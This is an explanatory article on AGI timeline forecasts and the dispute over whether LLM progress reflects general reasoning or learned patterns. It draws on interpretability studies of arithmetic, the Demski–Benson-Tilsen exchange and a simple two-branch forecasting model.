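# AGI timelines and the dispute over pattern-based competence

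## What AGI forecasts estimate and what this dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and published timelines differ by decades. Some forecasters expect AI that outperforms top experts as early as 2027. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 under one wording of the question and 2116 under another, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

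Some of this spread comes from definitions. Much of the rest comes from a dispute over how to interpret the progress of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models succeed at more kinds of work every year. They could be getting better at general reasoning, the ability to work out solutions to problems unlike those they have met before. Or they could be gaining pattern-based competence, which means they reuse solutions learned in training and succeed less often as problems become less similar to the ones they trained on. Gains in general reasoning would be progress towards AGI, but gains in pattern-based competence may not be, in which case nobody knows how much progress is still needed.

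### What a timeline is

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. For each year, it gives the probability that the system will exist by then. The median is the year when that probability reaches 50%.

Forecasters often quote only the median, which leaves out how uncertain the forecast is. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 10% chance that by mid-2027 an AI could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). His 50% point was mid-2032 and his 90% point was 2085. Lifland has since revised these figures, but their shape is typical. The median is five years after the 10% point, and the 90% point is more than fifty years after the median. Quoting only "2032" omits a one-in-ten chance of arrival within about eighteen months and a one-in-ten chance of a wait of sixty years or more.

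Forecasters can also fix a date and estimate the probability that a milestone arrives by then. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland's colleague Brendan Halstead gave the same coding milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead thought too confident. The AI Futures Project points out that the researchers in the 2023 survey gave very different answers depending on whether they supplied probabilities for given years or years for given probabilities, even though both formats should trace the same curve. This is a reason not to rely heavily on any single survey median.

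Forecasts also differ in their assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Other forecasters allow for delays from wars, bans and collapses, so two people who agree completely about the technology could still publish different medians.

### Four things a forecast can be about

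The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defines AGI by how a system works, so no list of completed tasks would settle whether a system qualifies. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) describes AGI as a system that affects the world in the same way humanity does. It develops ways of figuring things out, uses them to learn a great deal more, and then builds powerful artefacts with the results.

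In surveys, AI researchers are mostly asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that outperform humans at every task. Read literally, this is a very high bar, because machines would miss it if they failed to outperform humans at a single task. The 2047 median is for this milestone, and is 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. The 2116 median is for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues partly attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the AI Futures Project summarises the survey question as when all occupations will become *automatable*, and an occupation seems automatable once machines do every task in it better than people. The 69-year gap between the medians is therefore hard to explain except by the wording of the questions.

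Google DeepMind's safety researchers plan around "Exceptional AGI", which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* as a system that performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults across many kinds of non-physical work. This definition excludes robotics and allows the system to fall short on some non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that powerful AI of this kind will exist by 2030.

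The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, two of which matter most here. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly when it would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work. A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive first and still be mediocre at law, for example, because its definition covers only AI research.

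Even when the definition of AGI is settled, a forecast may concern the first working system, its wide deployment, or its visible effects on the economy. Economic effects can lag far behind a technology, as when factories took decades to turn electrification into productivity gains. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. They also warn that forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, whose median stood at about 2033 in early 2026, must use criteria that a referee can check. These criteria are narrower than most people's idea of AGI, so they are met sooner.

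People disagree about whether the same systems are already AGI. OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its Astra model on 3 September 2026. Later that month, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* how differently researchers use the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but would attempt anything that could be put into words. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since long before the current boom, thinks today's systems fall short because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet. Much of the argument over timelines depends on whether generality is judged by breadth, as Agüera y Arcas judges it, or by how little a system needs in order to learn, as Bach does.

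### How developers make a current model

An LLM begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set at random. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network a very large body of mostly human-written text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training minimises the average of −log *p*, called the loss, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A network that has learned some chemistry predicts a chemistry textbook better than one that hasn't, so the network gains knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text, even though the procedure isn't specific to chemistry or any other subject.

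A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. To make the model useful as an assistant, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, over many pairs. The developers then train a second network to predict these preferences and adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which companies began to scale up heavily in 2024. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times. An automatic check (a known answer, a test suite, a proof checker) accepts some attempts and rejects others, and training makes whatever led to the accepted ones more likely. This matters for the dispute because pretraining relies mostly on what people have already written, while here nobody has to show the model a solution, so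 it can find by trial and error a method that no one demonstrated.

Much of the improvement from this training is in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. An LLM does a limited amount of computation per token, so writing out steps gives it more total computation and a record of partial results to build on.

Developers also turn models into agents by adding software that lets them run commands, search the web or edit files. The software feeds the results back to the model as new text and repeats the process until the task is finished. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout. An agent can keep notes, but a week on a job does not ordinarily change the underlying model the way it would change a new employee. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for this missing ability to keep learning from experience.

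### The two arguments

Sarma and colleagues call the sufficiency of scaling (training existing kinds of model with more computing power and data) "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They split it into two questions, whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether the resulting abilities will ever add up to general intelligence. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second, and the dispute over pattern-based competence is mostly about the second.

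The argument for AGI soon is roughly that larger and better-trained models keep succeeding at more kinds of tasks, including many that nobody specifically trained them for. Its proponents say this range of success is hard to explain without some general ability, and that nobody has found an obstacle that would stop the trend short of human level. They conclude that AGI is probably near.

Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle in the current paradigm, broadly interpreted, that would limit AI to human level. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in December 2025 that deep learning had overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. He conceded that limitations in continual learning and data efficiency (how few examples a system needs to learn something) looked plausible. He would not have been very surprised if progress on them had covered only a small fraction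 of the distance to human level.

The opposing argument is that an LLM mostly acquires what its training data contains, and needs far more examples than a person does to learn each thing. The tasks people see it succeed at are disproportionately quick, easy to score and rich in worked examples. More training therefore adds learned patterns, but a system can acquire an enormous number of them without gaining the human ability to form new concepts and rework old ones. On this view, growth in the number of learned patterns does not show how far away general ability is.

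This is close to Benson-Tilsen's position. The conclusion that the time to AGI is unknown is easily overstated as a claim that AGI is far away. In 2023 he gave a 3–10% probability to AGI arriving within ten to fifteen years and another 40–45% to it arriving in the roughly forty-five years after that, which gives a median of about 2075 and a long tail after it. He called these numbers rough guesses and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would require.

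The two arguments conflict over whether wide success is hard to explain without general ability, but both are compatible with the same forecast of next year's test scores. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that a forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, and still have a long timeline if they doubt that benchmarks track progress towards high-level machine intelligence. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of the AI start-up Mechanize.

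### How far apart the forecasts are in late 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast on 10 November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development much.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them, producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He put Erdil's probability at about 20%. Kokotajlo's was above 50%, a difference both men regarded as not very large. Erdil's median for full automation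 is 2040, which can't be compared directly with 2027 because the targets differ.

Erdil traced that gap to the question of how far AI can accelerate AI research on a fixed supply of computing power. The question of learned patterns is not its main source. Patel's views also combine positions from both camps. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he still holds that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030, having said earlier in the year that it was at least most of a decade away. He thinks AI can automate AI research without first gaining those abilities.

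### Pattern-based does not mean weak

Someone can think current systems run on learned patterns without thinking they are weak. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar award. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that the system solved the problem without being able to do those things.

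An AI system can also be dangerous without being AGI. Benson-Tilsen, whose median for AGI was 2075, called the LLMs of 2023 scary and thought they should shorten people's timelines somewhat. His example of a catastrophic system that is not AGI is a fairly narrow AI that searches through arrangements of atoms until it finds a way to manufacture things with atomic precision. Sarma and colleagues describe a more immediate danger from AI that falls well short of general intelligence but is good at cyberattacks, biological research or persuasion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their safety frameworks with such systems in mind, so specific dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards whether or not the system is considered general.

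## What separates learned patterns from general reasoning

People on both sides of this dispute talk about patterns, novelty and generalisation, but they don't all mean the same thing by those words. They use at least five definitions of what separates learned patterns from general reasoning, and these classify the same systems differently. Addition is a good example for comparing them because it is simple enough to show exactly what each method does.

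### Three ways to add

Imagine three programs that add whole numbers below 1,000, and give each of them 347 + 285.

The first is a lookup table that holds the answers to half of the million possible pairs. If 347 + 285 is one of them, the program retrieves 632. If not, it can at best return the answer to a similar pair, such as 631 for 347 + 284.

The second program combines partial rules, none of which performs addition on its own. One rule applies when the first number is in the 300s and the second is between 250 and 299, and it favours answers between 550 and 700. Another applies when the numbers end in 47 and 85, and it favours answers ending in 32. Only 632 satisfies both, so the program gets 347 + 285 right even if it has never processed that pair before.

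The third carries digits, as children learn to do at school. It adds the right-hand column (7 + 5 = 12), writes the 2, carries the 1, and repeats the procedure for each remaining column.

All three programs are right about every pair in the table, so testing those pairs can't show which program is answering. Unseen pairs below 1,000 expose the lookup table but not the partial rules. To expose the rules, the tester needs longer numbers that produce a carry in every column. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, while 44,446 + 55,555 is 100,001. Changing one digit from 4 to 6 changes every digit of the answer. The carrying program gets both sums right, but rules about rough size and endings don't help with this change.

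Like the other two, though, it fails in base eight, where 5 + 4 is written 11. Its procedure assumes base ten, whereas a person who understands why carrying works only needs to be told which base to use. A flawless algorithm for one task therefore still falls some way short of general reasoning.

In the early 1900s, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic was picking up cues from the people around it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a cautionary tale in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt the ones psychologists use on babies and animals.

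### Five ways to draw the line

The most familiar distinction is between interpolation (handling cases that fall among the examples a system learned from) and extrapolation (handling cases outside them). Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written exchange with Benson-Tilsen. LLMs explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any flaw he could find, but made basic mistakes as soon as a question departed from the textbook. Demski hadn't tried this with models trained to reason at length, and models have since proved research-level theorems, so the example illustrates the distinction better than it describes current systems.

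"Outside" the training data is hard to define. Measured by size, 44,446 + 55,555 is far outside a training set of three-digit sums, but a program that adds column by column and carries handles it as five ordinary columns. Whether a problem counts as extrapolation therefore depends partly on the solver's method, which the definition was supposed to reveal. Demski adds that if human knowledge means only what people have written down, then a calculator is creative whenever it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

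Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work through unfamiliar problems. Vocabulary tests mostly measure the first and abstract puzzles the second. An LLM that picks up an invented notation from a few lines of its prompt is hard to classify. Its weights don't change, so in one sense it has only used what it already had, and Demski grants that a trained LLM is wholly crystallised in this sense. But after reading the prompt, it can do something it couldn't do before.

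François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Skill alone is a poor measure because, in the words of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzle tests built on his definition, unlimited training data lets developers "buy" it. In simplified form, Chollet's formula is

*intelligence = average over tasks of (value × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)*

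The tester chooses the scope of tasks, and the value of each task is the weight the tester gives it. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a working solution that the training examples leave undetermined. It is near zero if the test repeats the training, and high if the test demands something new. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might get. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for producing scores.

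The lookup table does badly by this measure because half a million examples taught it nothing beyond those examples. The carrying program extrapolates perfectly but also does badly, because its builder supplied the whole skill and it will never acquire another. Some people find this verdict odd. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. The other accepts that efficient learning manifests intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. ARC Prize, however, defines AGI entirely by this measure, as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

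Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas by where they came from. To have an idea "originarily" is to have come to understand it by oneself instead of copying it. He argues that children mostly learn to think about chairs for themselves and then attach the word "chair" to a concept they already have, whereas LLMs get the concept from people's use of the word. An originary idea doesn't have to be new to the world, because independent reinvention counts. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces hard cases for this definition, because a model may prove something in a way that nobody demonstrated, using only steps it learned from human text.

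Thane Ruthenis gives a fifth account in the March 2025 essay *A Bear Case*, adapting an idea of Cole Wyeth's. In this account, every possible problem is a point in a space, and an LLM can solve only the scattered problems whose solutions were in its training data and others very close to them. This is why, according to Ruthenis, an LLM can be superb at one task and hopeless at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do the second. Ruthenis grants that LLMs generalise a little, but thinks people greatly overestimate how much because they have a poor idea of what the training data contains.

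That ignorance also makes the account hard to refute, since anyone can explain a surprising success by supposing that something similar was in the data. The account also doesn't fit the program that adds by partial rules. A rule about numbers ending in 47 applies across the whole range, so the program can solve a problem where such rules overlap without having stored any example near it.

### What researchers have found inside networks

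Because a network's behaviour can mislead, some researchers try to reverse-engineer its computation from its weights and internal activity. In the clearest early success, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

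The network had worked out a method that uses trigonometry. It represents each number *a* as a position on a circle, at an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. To add *a* and *b* it combines the two rotations with the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a matching one for the sine. For every possible answer *c* it then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which peaks when *c* is correct. Some wrong answers score almost as high on a single circle, so the network uses five circles with different values of *w* and adds up the scores. When the researchers deleted those five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Deleting all the others slightly improved it.

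At first the network quickly memorised its training pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been developing gradually alongside the memorised answers, and that the sudden improvement came when a penalty on large weights removed those answers. Memorising and computing were different in kind here, but a single network contained both for a long stretch of training, in changing proportions, while its score on unseen pairs reflected mostly the memorising.

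Nobody had shown the network any trigonometry, so this looks like an originary idea, at least if the training process counts as part of the system. Nanda and colleagues also mention AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and, as other researchers had found, reinvented human opening theory. Both systems are extremely narrow, so originating an idea can't be sufficient for general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's criterion needs to require that a system originate ideas repeatedly and in any field.

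Later work extended the finding to multiplication modulo a prime. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks multiply with an orderly version of the circular method, and it attributes earlier suggestions of a different, less interpretable method to the use of the wrong mathematical tool. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network's activity looks messy until researchers analyze it in terms of these exponents. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same addition task.

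LLMs' arithmetic looked much less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step, without writing any reasoning. In Llama3-8B, about 1.5% of the neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the answers. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. The correct answer, 158, scored highest because many weak rules each raised its score. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule.

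They tested the account by switching rules off. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums to which it applied from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the rules relevant to a particular sum brought accuracy close to zero. The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more rules than the sums it got right, but the rules' combined push towards the right answer was weaker.

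This is almost exactly the second adding program. Nikankin and colleagues caution, though, that these models read a number such as 347 as a single token. Carrying needs separate digits, so models that read digits one at a time might work differently. They also defined the types of rule themselves, and given the multiplication case, a different set of categories might have led to a different result.

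Later studies found more structure. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for separate digit positions across a wide range of models, including ones that split numbers up differently, and concludes that LLMs do more than apply heuristics. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the carry as a continuous signal that the network rounds, with some noise, to a whole number. Such a network would follow something close to the school procedure, but would make mistakes when the signal fell near a rounding boundary. But the same paper also cites evidence that LLMs look only a few digits ahead for a carry, a weakness that 44,446 + 55,555 exposes. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites models that add well in normal notation but badly with unfamiliar symbols, or whose answers change when the two numbers are swapped.

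These studies mostly concern answers produced in one step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that writes out its working, at three successive stages of training. Dalton could tell from the model's internal activity whether a column had a carry, about equally well at the first stage and the last. But changing that activity to make the model behave as if a carry had appeared or vanished rarely worked. The better of the two main methods produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the final model, and the other never did. A network can contain information without using it the way a textbook algorithm would.

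Dalton took the model's written reasoning from each stage of training and had the versions from the other stages finish it. Reasoning written after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks led to more correct answers, whichever version finished it. Perhaps some of the algorithm is in the text, where each line becomes input to the next, and less of it is in the weights than researchers had assumed. Dalton knows of no study that has shown a conventional algorithm inside a reasoning model, and suspects that models use a mixture of heuristics and abstract reasoning.

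Research on questions that chain facts together has followed a similar course. To name the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands, a model has to connect the building to India and then India to New Delhi. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that successive layers of a network specialise in successive steps, much as an algorithm works through its steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that this ordering holds for two-step questions but breaks down as the number of steps grows. It proposes that hidden multi-step reasoning is probabilistic recall rather than strict symbolic computation.

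Some failures may also have a more mechanical explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that know two facts but can't combine them when the second falls outside the combinations they trained on. It attributes the failure to a mismatch between the layers that represent the fact and the layers that do the reasoning. If that is right, a model could avoid the problem by writing down the intermediate answer, "India", because it would then process the word again from its first layer. Whether a model looks like a pattern-matcher or a reasoner could therefore depend on whether it shows its working.

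### Connecting the dots

The experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) has become a test case for whether LLMs can form ideas of their own. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with made-up names, such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement said that City 50337 was Paris. When asked directly, the models named the hidden cities correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

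Models were trained on the inputs and outputs of functions named with random strings of letters, but never on the functions' definitions. They could then write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, including *x* + 14. They also did well with *x* + 883, which was unlikely to be common in their earlier training. In another task, models could tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time, which requires combining evidence from at least 122 examples for 90% confidence. Models were unreliable on harder functions, and only slightly better than the baseline when they had to compose two functions they had learned.

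Demski reads this as evidence that LLMs are somewhat creative, because they arrived at knowledge that no training document contained. Benson-Tilsen replies that the models were attaching a label to something they already had, and that this isn't the important part of having an idea. To Demski, this sounds like a "god of the gaps" argument that keeps redefining creativity as whatever AI has not yet done.

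Benson-Tilsen's description fits the Paris task well, since GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and had to work out which of its existing concepts the new name belonged to. It fits another task less well. Treutlein and colleagues trained some models on examples drawn at random from two unnamed functions, so there was no label to attach to a concept. Those models still picked out the right pair more often than the baseline, though they did poorly in absolute terms. But the functions were ones like 3*x* and *x* − 1, which appear many times in any LLM's training data. The experiment shows that a model can infer a hidden fact from thousands of scattered clues when it already has the concepts needed to state that fact. A better test of Benson-Tilsen's claim would hide something the model had no concept for beforehand, which none of the five tasks did.

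### Kind or degree

Neither Demski nor Benson-Tilsen believes in an absolute divide between crystallised and fluid intelligence. Demski described LLMs as mostly crystallised and a little fluid, and said that Benson-Tilsen considers them 100% crystallised. Benson-Tilsen answered, "Did I say that?" He thinks a trained LLM has a tiny but non-zero amount of fairly fluid intelligence, and that the whole apparatus, including the training process, has somewhat more.

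Benson-Tilsen and Demski also agree that a person who knew everything an LLM knows could do a great deal that LLMs (as of 2025) could not. They disagree about whether the small fluid part of LLMs' ability is an early version of the human ability. Benson-Tilsen suspects that it is structured oddly compared with the human kind, in which case more of it might lead to something other than human ability. Demski thinks creativity has several dimensions, most of them continuous, and answers differently for each. LLMs can combine learned concepts in new ways to a limited extent, and Demski expects larger models to get better at it. He is less sure whether LLMs can build new concepts while working in an unfamiliar area, and expects most improvement there to come from deliberate innovation by developers.

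The evidence from inside networks supports a mixed answer. Retrieving a stored sum and calculating it by rotating around a circle are different kinds of process, and storing more sums does not turn the first into the second. But a network can use both, along with partial rules and noisy approximations to an algorithm, so systems differ by degree in how much they rely on each. It makes more sense to ask how a particular model solves a particular kind of problem than whether LLMs in general reason.

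Enough recombined patterns might amount to general reasoning. The carrying program suggests how much simple patterns can do when they are reused. It needs only a table of the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and a procedure for applying the table in every column. These ingredients are as simple as the lookup table's, but the program can handle far more sums because it reuses them without limit. An LLM can reuse patterns much less within a single pass through its layers. Demski notes that even a network many times the size of a human brain would lose track of nested brackets beyond some depth, while a person could keep going with effort. He compares such networks to System 1, the psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking, and expects that developers can build broader reasoning on top of it. Chain of thought is one way to do so, since it lets a model apply the same patterns repeatedly to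 its own results.

Demski calls everything that follows from some combination of existing human knowledge its "deductive closure". He thinks a system that reached it would surpass every human expert at answering questions within their fields. An "inductive closure" would also contain whatever one could infer by generalising from those conclusions, then from the results, and so on. Benson-Tilsen objects that combining concepts isn't the same as making or remaking them, and that written text preserves little of how people do the latter, because they publish the finished idea and leave out the false starts. Demski expects models that keep improving at proving theorems to eventually have to invent abstractions as they go. If that happens, the distinction between recombining patterns and forming concepts will be hard to maintain.

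Human thinking also relies heavily on patterns. Adults remember that 7 + 5 is 12 rather than working it out, and many carry digits by a procedure they couldn't justify. Defenders of LLMs often point out that humans are also laughably bad at some subjects. Ruthenis thinks the comparison fails, because human weaknesses tend to cover whole subjects, while an LLM can fail at a near copy of a task it has mastered. On this view, relying on patterns doesn't count against a system, and what matters is how it handles problems its patterns don't cover. An adult who first gets 5 + 4 wrong in base eight can usually learn the idea in a few minutes and then apply it to base seven without another lesson.

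## How the distinction changes a forecast

Two people who agree about how fast current methods are improving and how hard new ideas are to find can still give very different chances of AGI within five years if they disagree about whether current methods are enough. In a small model with made-up inputs, that disagreement alone produces estimates of 56% and 5%.

### A model with two branches

Let *w* be the probability that current methods suffice, because the abilities LLMs are gaining really do add up to general reasoning. AGI then arrives on a short schedule, and *A*(*T*) is the probability that it arrives within *T* years. The remaining probability, 1 − *w*, goes to the case where LLMs are mostly gaining patterns and researchers still have to come up with *k* further ideas. *B*(*T*) is the probability that they find all of them within *T* years. The forecast is a weighted average of the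 short branch and the long one:

*P*(*T*) = *w* · *A*(*T*) + (1 − *w*) · *B*(*T*)

For the long branch, Benson-Tilsen suggested a starting point in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, namely a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for the *k*th event when events arrive at random but at a steady average rate, like calls to a switchboard. If researchers find *r* ideas a year on average, then

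*B*(*T*) = 1 − e^(−*rT*) × [1 + *rT* + (*rT*)²/2! + … + (*rT*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

Everything after the minus sign is the probability that fewer than *k* ideas have turned up by then.

Suppose *A*(5) is 0.7, and the long branch needs three ideas, which arrive at an average rate of one per decade. Over five years there is a 61% chance of no new idea, a 30% chance of exactly one and an 8% chance of exactly two. That leaves about a 1.4% chance of three or more, so *B*(5) is about 0.014.

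Someone who sets *w* at 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.014, which is 56%. Someone who sets it at 0.05 gets 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.014, which is 5%. Both use the same *A* and *B*, so the gap of 51 percentage points comes entirely from *w*.

The number of missing ideas and the rate at which they arrive also matter, but much more to one of these people than to the other:

| Ideas missing | Average rate | Long branch alone, 5 years | Forecast if *w* = 0.8 | Forecast if *w* = 0.05 |
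|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one per 10 years | 39% | 64% | 41% |
| 2 | one per 10 years | 9% | 58% | 12% |
| 3 | one per 10 years | 1.4% | 56% | 5% |
| 5 | one per 10 years | 0.02% | 56% | 4% |
| 3 | one per 5 years | 8% | 58% | 11% |
| 3 | one per 2 years | 46% | 65% | 47% |

With *w* at 0.8, the forecast stays between 56% and 65% under any assumptions about the long branch. With *w* at 0.05, it ranges from 4% to 47% depending on those assumptions. A sceptic who expects a long timeline therefore has to argue both that current systems lack something essential and that the missing ideas are several or slow to come. If only one idea is missing, and the field finds such ideas about once a decade, the sceptic should still give AGI a 41% chance within five years.

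The gap between the forecasts narrows over longer periods, so people who disagree about *w* disagree mostly about the next decade or two. Suppose that on the short branch, AGI continues to have a 70% chance of arriving in each five-year period if it hasn't arrived already. After thirty years, it has almost certainly arrived on that branch. On the long branch, which requires three ideas at a rate of one per decade, the chance that it has arrived is 58%. The overall forecasts are then 91% and 60%.

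### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the first ten to fifteen years and a median of about 2075, which looks like a forecast with a very small *w*. If *w* is 0.05 and three ideas are missing, arriving at a rate of one every twenty years, the chance is 6–9% over the first ten to fifteen years and the median is 51 years away, in 2074. Other combinations would fit about as well, so this doesn't mean that he thinks three ideas are missing.

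His reasons follow the same structure, though. He would have given the early period less than 3–10%, but he allowed for his own model being wrong. He put more probability on the decades after that because the field seemed to lack some necessary ideas, while the rest might take only a couple of decades. He would have chosen a later median if he had expected an AI winter (a long slump in funding and interest), but LLMs already looked able to make a lot of money. The long tail covers the collapse of civilisation, the possibility that AGI is extremely hard to make, and a small chance that humanity agrees not to make it for a long time.

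Two years later, in his exchange with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 0.5–1%, which implies a *w* of around 0.01 in the model. Demski's 60% puzzled him. He was also willing to argue with people who said 15%, but he wouldn't have found their number anomalous.

During that exchange, Demski gave three probabilities that a system able to do almost anything better than humans can will arrive by 2030: 60%, then 50%, and finally about 30%. This is a more demanding target than many definitions of AGI. With the *A* and *B* of the worked example, 60% corresponds to a *w* of 0.85 and 30% to a *w* of 0.42.

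His own description of his timelines has two branches as well. In the shorter scenario, fluent conversation comes with the general abilities that people had always expected to accompany it, and current systems are like the first aeroplanes, crude but of the right kind. In the longer scenario, fluency turned out to need less understanding than he had assumed. (How far impressive performance should raise *w* is a dispute of its own.)

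He lowered his estimate to 30% by going through the steps one at a time. For AI to start rapidly improving itself before 2030, he reasoned, either scaling alone would have to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, or one or two major shifts in training technique would have to be enough. He wasn't sure that either was plausible. He had earlier given his target no more than a 10% chance if only the size of training runs changed before July 2030.

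That last figure complicates the model, because it means that most of Demski's short branch also depends on new ideas. But the ideas he has in mind resemble earlier ones from AI companies, such as training on human preferences, which made ChatGPT possible in 2022, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which followed in 2024. By his count, such ideas arrive about once every two years. If AGI needs two more, the Erlang formula gives a 71% chance that both will arrive within five years, close to the 0.7 assumed for *A*.

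So Demski and Benson-Tilsen both think AGI depends on ideas that are still missing, and *w* is better understood as the probability that those ideas are of the ordinary kind. Benson-Tilsen thinks they are so rare that a researcher usually has none in a lifetime, a lucky one has one, and only an epochal genius has several. On this view, ten times as much spare time would not produce ten times as many. Demski replies that fields differ greatly in how hard new ideas are to find. In his experience, anyone who tries to speed up a typical algorithm can find a handful of improvements that together make it ten or a hundred times faster. AI developers can also test a change quickly and try again when it fails.

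If LLMs have a weak form of human general reasoning, a few more shifts like the past ones could plausibly strengthen it. If they have an enormous stock of learned patterns and almost no general reasoning, past shifts are a poor guide to how long AGI will take, because none of them supplied the missing ability. Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, that there is no strong evidence that the field has most of them, and that someone who doesn't know how many are missing should spread their probability widely, putting much of it on distant dates.

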